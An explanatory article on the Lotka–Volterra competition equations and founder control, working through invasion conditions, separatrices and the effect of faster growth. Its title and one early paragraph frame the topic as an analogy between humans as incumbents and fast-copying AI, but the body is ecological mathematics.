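# Founder control: when the population established first wins a competition, and whether this could protect humanity from fast-copying AI

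## What do the two-species competition equations say?

In ecology, founder control means that whichever of two competing populations establishes itself first keeps the other out. The idea comes from the Lotka–Volterra competition equations, a pair of formulas from the 1920s and 1930s that biology courses still use as the simplest account of how two populations compete. The population already in place is the incumbent, and the one that arrives second, usually in small numbers, is the newcomer.

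The question is whether being established first protects a population against a rival that multiplies much faster. It applies to humans and AI systems because people are the incumbents, and a computer can copy a program in minutes, while people need nearly two decades to raise an adult.

### One population, then a rival

Take a wood with red squirrels in it and nothing else that eats what they eat. While the wood is nearly empty, births minus deaths come to some steady figure per squirrel, say 0.5 a year. That figure is the intrinsic growth rate, r. As the wood fills, food runs short and growth per squirrel falls, until at some number, say 100, it reaches zero. That number is the carrying capacity, K. The simplest equation with both features is the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838:

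dN/dt = r N (1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of squirrels and dN/dt is its rate of change. Growth per head is r(1 − N/K), which falls in a straight line as N rises. Growth per head is 0.45 a year with ten squirrels in the wood, 0.05 with ninety, and negative above a hundred.

K is the population size at which growth stops, but it is easily mistaken for a fixed property of the place. Mallet (2012), in *The struggle for existence*, blames the term "carrying capacity" for this, because it suggests a limit set by resources. The American biologist Raymond Pearl, who rediscovered the logistic curve with Lowell Reed in 1920, fitted it to the United States and expected the population to level off at 197 million, but it grew past that number. The equation also doesn't require a food shortage. Lobry (2025), in *Évolution du principe d'exclusion compétitive*, derives the same curve both from microbes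 using up the nutrient in a dish and from animals with plenty to eat that fight whenever they meet.

Now let grey squirrels into the wood. Best (2023), in *Interacting populations 1*, uses the same pair of species to introduce the model. Each population gets its own logistic equation with one extra term for the harm its rival does:

dN1/dt = r1 N1 (1 − (N1 + α12 N2)/K1)

dN2/dt = r2 N2 (1 − (N2 + α21 N1)/K2)

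N1 is the number of reds and N2 the number of greys. Each species has its own intrinsic growth rate, r1 or r2, and its own carrying capacity, K1 or K2, which is the number at which it would settle if it had the wood to itself. The competition coefficients, α12 and α21, convert numbers of one species into equivalent numbers of the other. If α12 is 2, one extra grey slows the growth of the reds as much as two extra reds would. If α12 is 1, an extra grey slows it as much as an extra red, and if α12 is 0, the greys have no effect on the reds.

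The first number in each subscript is the population affected, and the second is the population causing the effect. So α12 is the effect of population 2 on population 1, and α21 is the effect of population 1 on population 2. *Direct competition and mutualism*, an online textbook chapter, traces this order to matrix notation, where the row comes before the column.

Suppose there are 30 reds and 20 greys, with r1 = 0.5, K1 = 100 and α12 = 2. The greys count as 40 reds, so the reds grow as if there were 70 reds in the wood, at 0.5 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.15 per head, compared with 0.35 without the greys. The Russian biologist Georgy Gause, in the 1934 book whose title Mallet borrowed, explained the bracket as the share of "still vacant places" in the environment. A newcomer of either species takes up some of those places, and α12 = 2 means that each grey takes up as many as two reds do.

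### Four outcomes

Whatever values the symbols take, the contest ends in one of four ways, leaving aside exact ties. Population 1 wins from any starting numbers. Population 2 wins from any starting numbers. Both persist. Or one of them wins, and which one depends on how many of each there were at the start. A single wood can produce all four. Let it hold 100 reds alone or 80 greys alone, and change nothing except the harm the two species do each other:

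| Effect of one grey on the reds (α12) | Effect of one red on the greys (α21) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Reds always win and settle at 100 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Greys always win and settle at 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both persist, at 80 reds and 40 greys |
| 2 | 1.5 | Either 100 reds or 80 greys, depending on the starting numbers |

"Always" here assumes that at least a few of each species are present at the start. In the equations, population sizes vary smoothly, so the losing population shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. A real population is a whole number of squirrels, so it would eventually die out.

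In Britain, grey squirrels have spread and red squirrels have declined. Best says that squirrelpox, an infectious disease, plays a significant part in this replacement, but the two equations leave out disease. The model also treats all members of a species as identical, whatever their age or size, and has them respond immediately to the current level of crowding. In the model, a population grows fastest per head when it is scarcest, though in nature the last few animals may struggle to find mates. Mallet concedes that logistic growth seldom appears in living populations, except roughly in some single-celled organisms, but defends the equations as a first approximation that works best near equilibrium. They are much better for finding out which outcomes are possible, and why, than for forecasting what will happen in a particular wood.

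### Where the model came from

Vito Volterra was a celebrated Italian mathematician in his sixties when the zoologist Umberto D'Ancona asked him why predatory fish had made up a larger share of Adriatic catches during the First World War. The answer grew into a general theory of species living together. Volterra (1928), in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species*, the English version of work from 1926, begins with two species that eat the same food. Each individual of species 1 reduces the food by an amount h1 and each individual of species 2 by h2, so the total shortage is h1N1 + h2N2. Growth per head is then

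ε1 − γ1(h1N1 + h2N2) for species 1, and ε2 − γ2(h1N1 + h2N2) for species 2,

where ε is growth with ample food and γ is how badly a shortage hits that species.

The bracket is the same in both expressions, and this settles the contest. Multiply the first expression by γ2 and the second by γ1, subtract, and the shortage cancels. What remains is a constant, and integrating it gives

N1^γ2 / N2^γ1 = C e^((ε1γ2 − ε2γ1)t)

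If ε1/γ1 is larger than ε2/γ2, the right-hand side grows without limit. The food supply caps N1, so N2 must fall towards zero. The species that can keep growing when food is scarcer therefore wins. The starting numbers affect only the constant C. A large head start delays the loser's extinction but doesn't prevent it, so Volterra's version has no founder control.

Alfred Lotka, a chemist by training who worked in the United States, shares the credit, though less for competition than the equations' name suggests. Lotka's 1925 book *Elements of Physical Biology* covers competition for food very briefly, and a footnote by Volterra credits the book only with the predator-prey case. Lotka's main contribution to the theory of competition came in 1932, when Lotka questioned why the same h1 and h2 should appear in both equations. Using the same values assumes that the two species eat the same foods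 in the same proportions, which Lotka thought "rather narrow" and unnecessary.

In the squirrel notation, Volterra's assumption makes each competition coefficient the reciprocal of the other. If a grey counts as two reds, a red must count as half a grey. Once each species has its own weights, α12 and α21 can take any values, and the other two outcomes become possible. Lotka noticed that both species might now survive, and said this fitted nature better because many species that share food live together. Lobry points out that Lotka did not develop the idea further.

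In his 1934 book, Gause wrote the equations in terms of r, K and α, called the α's "coefficients of the struggle for existence", and compared the equations with experiments on mixed cultures of microbes. The fit was uneven. For two yeasts, calculation and experiment agreed completely only in cultures with oxygen, where alcohol was almost the only thing limiting growth. Without oxygen, other waste products complicated the result.

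A year later, Gause and the physicist Alexander Witt published the diagrams that students still draw, in *Behavior of Mixed Populations and the Problem of Natural Selection* (1935). Each axis shows the number of one species, so every possible mixture is a point on the diagram. One line joins all the mixtures at which population 1 stops growing, and a second line does the same for population 2. Each population grows when the point lies below its own line and shrinks when the point lies above it. Both lines are straight and slope downwards. If one line lies wholly outside the other, the population with the outer line always wins. The lines can also cross in two ways. In one, the populations coexist lastingly, and in the other, the winner depends on the starting numbers.

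In *Modeling Income Distribution with the Gause-Witt Population Ecology System*, Ribeiro (2025) goes through the four diagrams before applying them to the incomes of Brazil's richest 1% and everyone else. Ribeiro thinks the model should be named after Gause and Witt, and complains that textbooks often credit only Lotka and Volterra and omit the 1935 paper. Witt had little chance to seek credit himself, because Soviet police arrested him in the purges of 1937 and he died in a camp in Kolyma soon afterwards.

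### Founder control, dominance and priority effects

The outcome that depends on starting numbers has several names. Lobry calls it weak exclusion, because one species excludes the other but the equations alone do not determine which. Ribeiro calls it "unstable coexistence", because there is a mixture at which neither population changes. In the last row of the table, that mixture is 30 reds and 35 greys, and almost any disturbance to it sends the wood towards all reds or all greys. Mathematicians call such a system bistable, because it has two stable outcomes and the starting point decides between them.

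The term "founder control" comes from the ecologist Peter Yodzis. His book *Competition for space and the structure of ecological communities* (1978) covers organisms that stay where they settle, in habitats from forests to mussel beds, and gives one chapter to founder-controlled communities and another to dominance-controlled ones. On some shores, a mussel that has a patch of rock keeps it no matter which species arrives later (founder control), while on others a stronger species grows over whatever was there (dominance control).

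*On the stabilizing effect of specialist predators on founder-controlled communities* (Schreiber, 1998) distinguishes founder control from dominance in general terms. Under founder control, the competitors are roughly equal in ability, and the species that establishes itself first stops the others from invading. Under dominance, one species of each pair excludes the other. For two populations, dominance covers both cases in which the same population wins from any starting numbers. The mathematics doesn't require rough equality, though. In the last row of the table, founder control holds even though the greys do more harm than the reds and have the smaller carrying capacity. Schreiber's formal definition requires that any species at its carrying capacity make the growth of every other species negative.

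LibreTexts' *Lotka Volterra formulation* states that the sound test of a competition's outcome is whether a population can increase from low numbers against an established rival. Founder control is commonly described as the case where each population harms the other more than itself, but the matching rule for coexistence, that each harms itself more than the other, is inexact according to the same source.

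Ecologists call any effect of arrival order on the outcome a priority effect. Founder control is an extreme kind, because the late arrival gets nothing. In a milder kind, two tree species might both persist in a forest, with whichever came first remaining more common. In Volterra's model of two species sharing one food, arrival order can delay the final result but doesn't change it.

The Lotka–Volterra equations have no term for when a species arrived. They predict the same future for two woods with the same numbers of red and grey squirrels today, whatever happened last year. Arriving first helps a species only because it has had time to become numerous. If a hard winter or a cull wipes out its lead in numbers, it loses the advantage.

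Fast multiplication can therefore be dangerous, because a species that multiplies fast needs less time to become numerous. But that species may not also tolerate crowding well. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth of a mixed population*, compared two single-celled pond animals, *Paramecium caudatum* and *Paramecium aurelia*. *P. caudatum* had the higher rate of increase, while *P. aurelia* was better at withstanding the waste products that build up as a culture fills. In the equations, the rate of increase is r, and resistance to waste affects the competition coefficients. Mallet would write the crowding terms without K, and this change of notation affects what a higher r does.

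## When exactly does the starting number decide the winner?

Founder control between red and grey squirrels requires that a few greys cannot increase in a wood full of reds, and that a few reds cannot increase in a wood full of greys. If only one species can increase when rare, it wins every time. If both can, both persist.

### Growth when rare

Suppose the reds have had the wood to themselves and have reached their carrying capacity, K1. Two or three greys arrive. They are too few to crowd one another, so N2 inside the bracket of the grey equation is practically zero, while N1 equals K1. Growth per grey is then

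r2 (1 − α21 K1/K2)

This is the greys' growth rate when they are rare. In *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion in a population*, Badali and Zilman (2019) use the same expression for the rate at which a small group of newcomers grows or shrinks beside an established rival. Ecologists also call it the invasion growth rate, which Orr, Armitage and Letten define in *Coexistence theory for microbial ecology, and vice versa* as a species' long-term average growth rate after it enters an established community at very low density.

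The fraction compares α21K1, the number of greys that a full population of reds counts as, with K2, the number of greys the wood can hold. In the wood where starting numbers decided the winner, 100 reds counted as 150 greys, but the wood could hold only 80. Growth per grey was therefore r2 × (1 − 150/80), or −0.875 r2, and the newcomers died out. Reds arriving in a wood full of greys also died out, because 80 greys counted as 160 reds in a wood with room for 100, so growth per red was −0.6 r1.

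Each population keeps the other out, then, when

α21 > K2/K1 and α12 > K1/K2

With K1 = 100 and K2 = 80, the thresholds are 0.8 and 1.25, and they account for all four outcomes in the wood:

| Effect of one red on the greys (α21) | Effect of one grey on the reds (α12) | Which species can increase when rare | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Below 1.25 | Reds only | Reds always win |
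| Below 0.8 | Above 1.25 | Greys only | Greys always win |
| Below 0.8 | Below 1.25 | Both | Both persist |
| Above 0.8 | Above 1.25 | Neither | Starting numbers decide |

The intrinsic growth rate r2 is outside the bracket, so it affects how quickly the newcomers increase or die out, but not which happens. In the textbook chapter *Models for Interacting Populations*, Murray gives a full derivation and concludes that in the whole model, too, the ratio of the two growth rates doesn't affect which outcomes are stable.

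Multiplying the two conditions cancels the carrying capacities and leaves α12α21 > 1. In Volterra's model the coefficients are reciprocals, so their product is always 1 and a head start can never change which population wins.

### Why "both coefficients above one" can mislead

Many accounts of founder control give the simpler condition that both competition coefficients exceed one. This is exact only when the carrying capacities are equal, because then K1/K2 and K2/K1 are both 1. With unequal capacities, founder control may not occur even though both coefficients exceed one, and it can occur when one of them is below one.

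If α12 is 1.1 and α21 is 1.2 in the same wood, both coefficients exceed one, so the simple rule predicts founder control. But 80 greys now count as only 88 reds, and the wood holds 100 reds, so there is room for 12 more. A few reds can therefore increase among the greys, while a few greys still can't increase among the reds, so the reds win from any starting numbers. Murray describes a similar case in which large and small animals graze the same field. Both coefficients are exactly 1, but the field can hold more of the small animals, so the large ones die out.

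The usual phrase "each harms the other more than itself" is exact if harm means the share of available room an animal takes up. In the wood where starting numbers decided the winner, one red took up 1/100 of the room for reds and 1.5/80, or nearly 2/100, of the room for greys. One grey took up 1/80 of the room for greys and 2/100 of the room for reds. Each animal therefore took up a larger share of its rival's room than of its own. Murray builds this comparison into the model by measuring each population as a fraction of its carrying capacity. The rule "both above one" is always right for the rescaled coefficients, α12K2/K1 and α21K1/K2.

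Song, Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling the effects of external perturbations on coexistence and priority effects*, warn of a related confusion. Ecologists use "competition strength" both for the amount by which one animal lowers a species' growth per head and for that amount divided by the affected species' r. Suppose r is 1 a year for species 1 and 2 a year for species 2, and each member of species 1 lowers growth per head by 0.010 in its own species and by 0.015 in the other. Species 1 then harms its rival more than itself in absolute terms, but less as a share of r, since it lowers its rival's growth by 0.75% and its own by 1%. The two species can coexist if species 2 also lowers its rival's growth by a smaller share than its own.

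The best-known classroom example of founder control breaks the simple rule too. Steven Strogatz's textbook *Nonlinear Dynamics and Chaos* (1994) puts rabbits and sheep on the same grass, and Chatterjee and Acharyya (2022), in *Critical Slowing Down along the Separatrix of Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition*, took its equations for their simulations:

dx/dt = x(3 − x − 2y)

dy/dt = y(2 − x − y)

Here x is the number of rabbits and y the number of sheep, which could be counted in hundreds. Brock explains in *Rabbits vs. Sheep* that rabbits breed faster, but sheep usually win when the two fight over a tuft of grass. Factoring 3 out of the first bracket gives 3x(1 − (x + 2y)/3), so the rabbits have r = 3, K = 3 and α12 = 2. Factoring 2 out of the second gives the sheep r = 2, K = 2 and α21 = 1.

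One coefficient is therefore exactly 1, not above it, but both exceed their thresholds, which are K2/K1 = 2/3 for α21 and K1/K2 = 1.5 for α12. A few sheep in a field with 3 units of rabbits have a per-head growth rate of 2 − 3 = −1, and a few rabbits in a field with 2 units of sheep have a rate of 3 − 4 = −1. The field ends up with either 3 units of rabbits or 2 units of sheep. As in the squirrel wood, there is also an unstable mixture, here one unit of each.

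### Two equal rivals

Suppose two populations differ only in their starting numbers. Each has a carrying capacity of 1,000 and an intrinsic growth rate of 1 a year, and each rival slows a population's growth as much as 1.5 of its own members would. Whichever population is rare while the other is at carrying capacity has a per-capita growth rate of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 a year. Ten newcomers facing 1,000 incumbents therefore shrink to about six after a year and to fewer than one after five.

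Gause and Witt's diagram plots population 1 on the horizontal axis and population 2 on the vertical axis. Population 1 stops growing along the line N1 + 1.5N2 = 1,000, which runs from 1,000 on the horizontal axis to 667 on the vertical axis. Population 2 stops growing along the mirror image of that line, which runs from 667 on the horizontal axis to 1,000 on the vertical axis. Each population has a carrying capacity of 1,000, well above the 667 needed to stop its rival from growing.

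The two lines cross and divide the diagram into four regions. Both populations grow in the region near the corner where both are small, and both shrink in the region far from that corner. In the wedge along the horizontal axis, population 1 grows while population 2 shrinks. For example, with 700 of population 1 and 100 of population 2, population 1 is as crowded as it would be with 850 members and no competitor, so it grows. Population 2 is as crowded as it would be with 1,150, so it shrinks. These changes move the mixture further into the wedge, so it never leaves and population 1 wins. In the wedge along the vertical axis, population 2 wins in the same way.

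At the crossing point neither population changes. By symmetry the two numbers are equal there, so N + 1.5N = 1,000 and N = 400. For unequal rivals, Badali and Zilman give the general formula for the number of population 1 at the crossing:

(K1 − α12K2)/(1 − α12α21)

Here that is −500/−1.25, which is also 400. The total of 800 is less than either population would reach alone. If the coefficients were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the lines would cross at 667 of each, a total of 1,333, and the two populations would coexist at those numbers.

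The mixture of 400 and 400 is unstable because a small difference between the two populations grows. If ten are added to each population, both experience crowding of 1,025 and shrink back. But if ten are moved from population 2 to population 1, giving 410 and 390, population 1 experiences 410 + 585 = 995 and grows slightly, while population 2 experiences 390 + 615 = 1,005 and shrinks slightly.

Mathematicians measure these responses with eigenvalues, the rates at which small displacements in particular directions grow or shrink. They are calculated from the slopes of the two growth equations at the crossing point. One extra member of population 1 lowers its own population's total growth by 0.4 a year, and one extra member of population 2 lowers population 1's total growth by 0.6. The same is true with the populations swapped. When both numbers rise by the same amount, the two effects add,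 and the eigenvalue is −0.4 − 0.6 = −1. When one rises and the other falls by the same amount, the effects partly cancel, and the eigenvalue is −0.4 + 0.6 = +0.2.

The eigenvalue of −1 means that an excess or shortage shared by both populations shrinks by about 63% a year. The eigenvalue of +0.2 means that a difference between them grows by about 22% a year, doubling about every three and a half years. A resting point with one negative and one positive eigenvalue is called a saddle point, because a ball on a horse's saddle rolls back to the middle if it moves forwards or backwards, but falls off if it moves sideways.

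### The line between winning and losing

The separatrix is the curve that divides the starting numbers from which population 1 wins from those from which population 2 wins. For these equal rivals it is the line of equal numbers, and a subtraction proves it. Take the growth per head of population 2 away from that of population 1, and everything cancels except

0.5 × (N1 − N2)/1,000

If the two populations are equal in number, they have the same growth per head and stay equal. If population 1 is larger, it has the higher growth per head, so its share of the total keeps rising. This holds for any starting numbers, not just those near the saddle point.

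Start with 510 of population 1 and 490 of population 2. Solving the equations numerically gives:

| Years | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 510 | 490 |
| 5 | 423 | 378 |
| 10 | 463 | 340 |
| 15 | 569 | 249 |
| 20 | 788 | 100 |
| 25 | 960 | 15 |

Both populations shrink at first because their total is above the 800 that the mixture can hold. For several years they stay near 400 each and seem to coexist, but the gap between them is growing the whole time. Eventually the gap becomes large enough to see, and population 2 collapses, with one member left by about year 30. Starting with 490 and 510 gives the same table with the columns exchanged, so moving 20 individuals from one population to the other changes which one survives.

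When the initial lead is smaller, the losing population takes longer to collapse. With 501 against 499, the same collapse comes about eleven and a half years later. Each halving of the initial gap adds another three and a half years, so the delay grows logarithmically as the starting point gets closer to the separatrix. Chatterjee and Acharyya found this pattern in the rabbits-and-sheep model when they fixed the initial number of sheep at 1.25 units or more and moved the initial number of rabbits towards the separatrix. Their runs with fewer sheep, starting below the saddle point, didn't show it clearly, although the eigenvalues imply the same delay there. So even if two populations have coexisted for years, one may still be heading for extinction.

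In the equations, two populations that start at exactly 500 each move to the saddle point and stay there, but Murray expects random fluctuations to push any real pair off the separatrix, after which one of them dies out. Chance also matters when the populations are near the separatrix. Badali and Zilman simulate a version of the model in which births and deaths happen at random. With both populations at 400, each would have about 400 births and 400 deaths a year, enough to shift the gap between them by about 40 in a typical year. That is twice the lead that decided the contest in the table. Such shifts make almost no difference when 1,000 incumbents meet ten newcomers.

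Fassoni and Braga (2019) prove in *Resilience Analysis for Competing Populations* that whenever the model has founder control, the separatrix starts where both populations are zero, passes through the saddle point and always rises. So the more incumbents there are, the more newcomers it takes to displace them. The separatrix is a straight line when the two growth rates are equal and a curve otherwise.

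The straight line doesn't have to be the line of equal numbers. In the squirrel wood, the saddle point is at 30 reds and 35 greys, so if both species had the same r, the greys would win only if they started with more than seven animals for every six reds. With 60 reds and 65 greys at the start, the reds would win despite being outnumbered.

Fassoni and Braga define the "precariousness" of an incumbent population as the smallest number of newcomers that can displace it. Despite the name, a higher figure means a safer population. For the two equal rivals, precariousness equals the number of incumbents. A full population of 1,000 is safe from fewer than 1,000 newcomers arriving at once. If a disaster has cut it to 300, then 301 newcomers are enough to displace it.

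### Niche overlap and fitness ratio

Much recent work on founder control uses the vocabulary of modern coexistence theory, a framework that the ecologist Peter Chesson and colleagues developed to explain how competing species manage to live together. It writes the equations without K:

dN1/dt = r1 N1 (1 − a11N1 − a12N2)

dN2/dt = r2 N2 (1 − a21N1 − a22N2)

Each crowding effect, a_ij, is the share of species i's growth that one member of species j takes away. In the earlier notation, a11 is 1/K1, a12 is α12/K1, a22 is 1/K2 and a21 is α21/K2. The two conditions for founder control become a21 > a11 and a12 > a22. As before, this means that one member of either species takes up a larger share of the other species' room than of its own species' room.

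Chesson combined the four effects into two numbers. Ke and Letten (2018), in *Coexistence theory and the frequency-dependence of priority effects*, use them in this form:

niche overlap: ρ = √(a12a21/(a11a22))

fitness ratio: f2/f1 = √(a11a12/(a22a21))

Niche overlap compares how much the species harm each other with how much each harms itself. It is 0 if the species don't affect each other, and 1 if, on average, a member of the other species harms a species as much as one of its own members does. The name doesn't fit values above 1, because two niches can't overlap more than completely. The fitness ratio shows which species has the overall advantage, and is above 1 if species 2 does.

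Founder control requires ρ to be above 1 and the fitness ratio to lie between 1/ρ and ρ. Substituting the definitions reduces the upper limit to a21 > a11 and the lower limit to a12 > a22, so this is the same condition in another form. Coexistence requires ρ to be below 1 and the fitness ratio to lie between ρ and 1/ρ. If the fitness ratio is not between ρ and 1/ρ, the fitter species wins from any starting numbers.

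The two equal rivals have ρ = 1.5 and a fitness ratio of 1, in the middle of the range from 0.67 to 1.5. For the rabbits and sheep, ρ is 1.41 and the fitness ratio is 0.94, inside the range from 0.71 to 1.41. The squirrels with coefficients of 1.1 and 1.2 have ρ = 1.15, so the range is only 0.87 to 1.15. Their fitness ratio of 0.77 is outside that range, so the reds win.

Ke and Letten's example shows how a pair can pass from coexistence to founder control without either species becoming more harmful to the other. They set a12 to 0.96, a21 to 0.8, and each species' self-crowding to 1.4. Then ρ is 0.63, the fitness ratio is 1.10, and the two coexist. When they lower only the self-crowding, to 0.64, the fitness ratio stays at 1.10 but ρ rises to 1.37. Each species now harms its rival more than itself, so a population that starts at 1 excludes one that starts at 0.2, whichever species it is.

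Grainger, Letten and colleagues (2019) measured these quantities in yeasts from flower nectar. *Applying modern coexistence theory to priority effects* describes founder control as the result of strong destabilizing differences combined with weak fitness differences. Differences are destabilizing when rivals harm a species more than its own members do. The fitness differences must be small enough for the weaker competitor to resist displacement once established. The formulas don't show r explicitly, but Song and colleagues point out that they still include it, because each crowding effect has already been divided by r.

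### Which priority effects fit the scheme

Some ecologists had proposed describing priority effects in general in terms of niche overlap and fitness ratio. Ke and Letten argue that this description works only for priority effects with positive frequency dependence, in which a species grows better as its share of the community increases.

The equal rivals have this property. When there are 800 animals in total, a population of 720 grows at 16% a year and a population of 80 shrinks at 16% a year. If the two populations swap sizes, they also swap growth rates, even though the individuals themselves haven't changed.

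The restriction exists because ρ and the fitness ratio are both calculated from fixed crowding effects, so for a given pair of species they are the same whichever arrived first. Arrival order then matters only by changing the size of each population, and it has a lasting effect only if the larger population keeps increasing its lead.

For many animals and plants, arriving first also changes how much harm each individual does. Zou and Rudolf, in *Bridging theory and experiments of priority effects*, describe dragonfly and damselfly larvae that arrive early and grow large enough to eat the late ones, and reef fish that become more aggressive towards later arrivals. Because the crowding effects depend on arrival order, the same two species have a different niche overlap and fitness ratio when species 1 comes first than when species 2 does. Zou and Rudolf call these priority effects trait-dependent.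 They can happen within a single generation, before either species has had time to outbreed the other, and they can turn coexistence into exclusion or the reverse.

An early arrival may also leave no food for later ones. Grainger and colleagues don't count that alone as a priority effect, because their definition requires positive frequency dependence to prevent each species from invading the other when it is rare.

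Zou and Rudolf suggest that reversing the outcome under founder control might mean changing the relative numbers of the two species. If the advantage instead comes from size or behaviour gained by arriving early, it might mean changing when each species arrives.

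## Does faster growth help the newcomer?

The effect of a higher growth rate depends on whether the newcomer's carrying capacity rises too. If the carrying capacity stays the same, a higher growth rate (r2) can't turn a scarce newcomer's decline into an increase, and it can make the newcomer die out sooner. If the carrying capacity also rises, faster growth can guarantee that the newcomer wins.

The two equal rivals, each with a carrying capacity of 1,000 and a coefficient of 1.5, show both possibilities. Population 1 is now the incumbent and population 2 is the newcomer. From here on, r1 stays at 1 a year while r2 rises.

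### Raising r2 and nothing else

When a few newcomers face 1,000 incumbents, their growth rate per head is r2 × (1 − 1.5), or −0.5 r2, so a higher r2 makes them decline faster. With r2 at 1, the group of ten takes nearly five years to fall below one. With r2 at 10 it takes under six months, and with r2 at 100 it takes about seventeen days.

Faster growth speeds up the newcomers' decline because their growth rate, r2, multiplies the effect of crowding as well as the growth. Each incumbent lowers the newcomers' growth per head by 0.0015 × r2. If the newcomers breed ten times as fast, every neighbour also reduces their growth by ten times as much, so they go through the same births and deaths in less time.

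For larger groups of newcomers, r2 does affect who wins, because it bends the separatrix. The saddle point stays at 400 of each, since neither growth rate appears in the formula for it. Fassoni and Braga prove that raising r2/r1 lowers the separatrix wherever there are fewer incumbents than at the saddle point, and raises it wherever there are more. Numerical solutions of the equations give the number of newcomers needed to win, rounded here:

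| Incumbents at the start | Newcomers needed if r2 = 1 | If r2 = 2 | If r2 = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 30 | Fewer than 1 |
| 200 | 200 | 110 | 2 |
| 300 | 300 | 240 | 44 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 500 | 500 | 590 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,950 | 220,000 |

The top rows describe a race for open ground. While both populations are tiny, crowding hardly matters and each grows exponentially, N1 in proportion to e^(r1t) and N2 in proportion to e^(r2t). Raising N1 to the power r2/r1 turns its growth factor into e^(r2t) as well, so the ratio of N2 to N1^(r2/r1) stays constant. Near zero the separatrix therefore follows

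N2 = c N1^(r2/r1)

where c depends on the coefficients and growth rates. For r2 = 2, c comes to about 1/300. Ten incumbents on otherwise empty ground would then need to face only a third of a newcomer to lose, so a single newcomer beats them.

In the bottom rows, where the incumbents are already numerous, a faster newcomer must arrive in larger numbers to win. The 220,000 newcomers in the last cell are 220 times what the place can hold, so nearly all of them die almost at once. They harm the incumbents only while they last, and a higher r2 shortens that time. While the newcomers vastly outnumber everything else, N1 falls in proportion to N2^(1.5 r1/r2). With r2 = 10 the exponent is 0.15, so when the newcomers fall tenfold, the incumbents shrink by about 29%, compared with about 3% when r2 = 100.

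Fassoni and Braga give a simple formula for the whole curve, which for these rivals is N2 ≈ 400 (N1/400)^(r2/r1). It is exact when the growth rates are equal. When they differ, it has the right shape but overstates how well a full population is protected. For r2 = 10, it gives nearly 4 million newcomers instead of 220,000.

### The limit of a very fast newcomer

As r2/r1 grows without limit, the separatrix approaches the vertical line N1 = 400. In that limit, an incumbent population below 400 loses to even a few newcomers, while one above 400 survives a single burst of any finite size, though it may not survive a steady inflow.

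To see where the 400 comes from, let the newcomers settle before the incumbents have had time to change. With N1 held still, the newcomers go to the number at which their own growth stops:

N2 = 1,000 − 1.5 N1

If N1 is above 667, this is negative, so the newcomers vanish. Otherwise the incumbents live beside that many newcomers, and their growth per head is

1 − (N1 + 1.5 × (1,000 − 1.5 N1))/1,000 = −0.5 + 1.25 N1/1,000

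which is zero at N1 = 400. Suppose 500 incumbents meet a million very fast newcomers. The newcomers crash to 250 before the incumbents have lost anyone to speak of. Those 250 count as 375 incumbents, for a total crowding of 875, so the incumbents increase, and each extra incumbent leaves less room for newcomers. Starting from 300 incumbents, the newcomers settle at 550 instead. Total crowding is 1,125, and the incumbents begin to shrink.

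Fassoni and Braga also consider the opposite limit, in which the newcomers breed far more slowly than the incumbents. They show that the separatrix becomes the horizontal line N2 = 400, so just over 400 newcomers can displace a full population of 1,000 incumbents. Crowding cuts the incumbents to just under 400 almost immediately, while the newcomers hardly shrink. They conclude that in a crowded place each side does better by breeding more slowly, and that an abundant population that drastically cuts its reproduction cannot be invaded.

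All of these calculations assume that the two populations are evenly mixed in one place. If they spread across land instead, each may hold its own territory, and the winner depends on which way the border between them moves. *Propagation speed of traveling waves for diffusive Lotka-Volterra system with strong competition* (Nakamura and Ogiwara, 2025) analyzes such moving borders under founder control. It shows that when the two species differ only in how fast they spread, the faster spreader takes over across a wider range of conditions than earlier proofs had covered. But when the competition coefficients differ enough, changing the growth rates or the speed of spread cannot reverse the border's direction.

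### Letting the carrying capacity rise as well

Verhulst's own equation of 1838 had no K in it. Verhulst wrote

dN/dt = rN − aN²

where a is the amount by which each member lowers everyone's growth per head. Growth stops at N = r/a, so r/a takes the place of K. With r = 1 and a = 0.001 the population levels off at 1,000. If r doubles and a stays the same, it levels off at 2,000.

With a rival added, the equations become

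dN1/dt = N1 (r1 − a11N1 − a12N2)

dN2/dt = N2 (r2 − a22N2 − a21N1)

Here the a's are absolute amounts of growth lost per head, whereas in Chesson's version of the equations they are shares of r. For the equal rivals, a11 and a22 are 0.001, and a12 and a21 are 0.0015. As long as both growth rates are 1, every prediction is the same as before.

The predictions separate when r2 rises. The incumbents still settle at r1/a11 = 1,000, and a few newcomers among them grow at

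r2 − a21 r1/a11 = r2 − 1.5

A few newcomers among a full population of incumbents grow at r2 − 1.5, which is −0.5 when r2 is 1, −0.1 when r2 is 1.4, and +0.1 when r2 is 1.6. Rare newcomers can increase once r2/r1 exceeds a21/a11. By the same reasoning, a few incumbents among a full population of newcomers grow at 1 − 1.5 r2, which is positive only if r2 is below 0.67.

So founder control holds only when r2/r1 lies between 0.67 and 1.5. Below 0.67 the incumbents win from any starting numbers, and above 1.5 the newcomers do. *Competitive Lotka-Volterra systems with random catastrophes* (Ferragu, Marguet and Smadi, 2026) states the general condition in the same way, with the ratio of growth rates lying between two thresholds that depend only on the competition terms.

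The newcomer's prospects improve well before it leaves the window. With r2 = 1.4, the unstable mixture moves from 400 of each to 880 incumbents and 80 newcomers. A landing party that would have needed 1,000 members now needs about 95. The two ways of growing faster compare as follows, for newcomers arriving among 1,000 incumbents:

| Newcomer's growth rate relative to the incumbent's | Newcomers needed if carrying capacity stays fixed | Newcomers needed if carrying capacity rises with r2 |
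|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 1,150 | 400 |
| 1.4 | 1,320 | 95 |
| 2 | 1,950 | Any number |
| 10 | 220,000 | Any number |

The more incumbents harm newcomers relative to one another, the larger the growth advantage they can withstand. In Verhulst's form, they can shut out a newcomer that grows a hundred times as fast only if each incumbent reduces the newcomer's growth by at least a hundred times as much as it reduces another incumbent's.

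Breeding slowly also fails to protect the incumbents in this form of the model. If they halve their growth rate to 0.5, they level off at 500 instead of 1,000. With the newcomers' growth rate, r2, still at 1, the ratio of growth rates is 2, which is outside the window, so the newcomers win whatever the starting numbers. Fassoni and Braga's abundant, slow-breeding population is safe only if it can cut its births without becoming less abundant.

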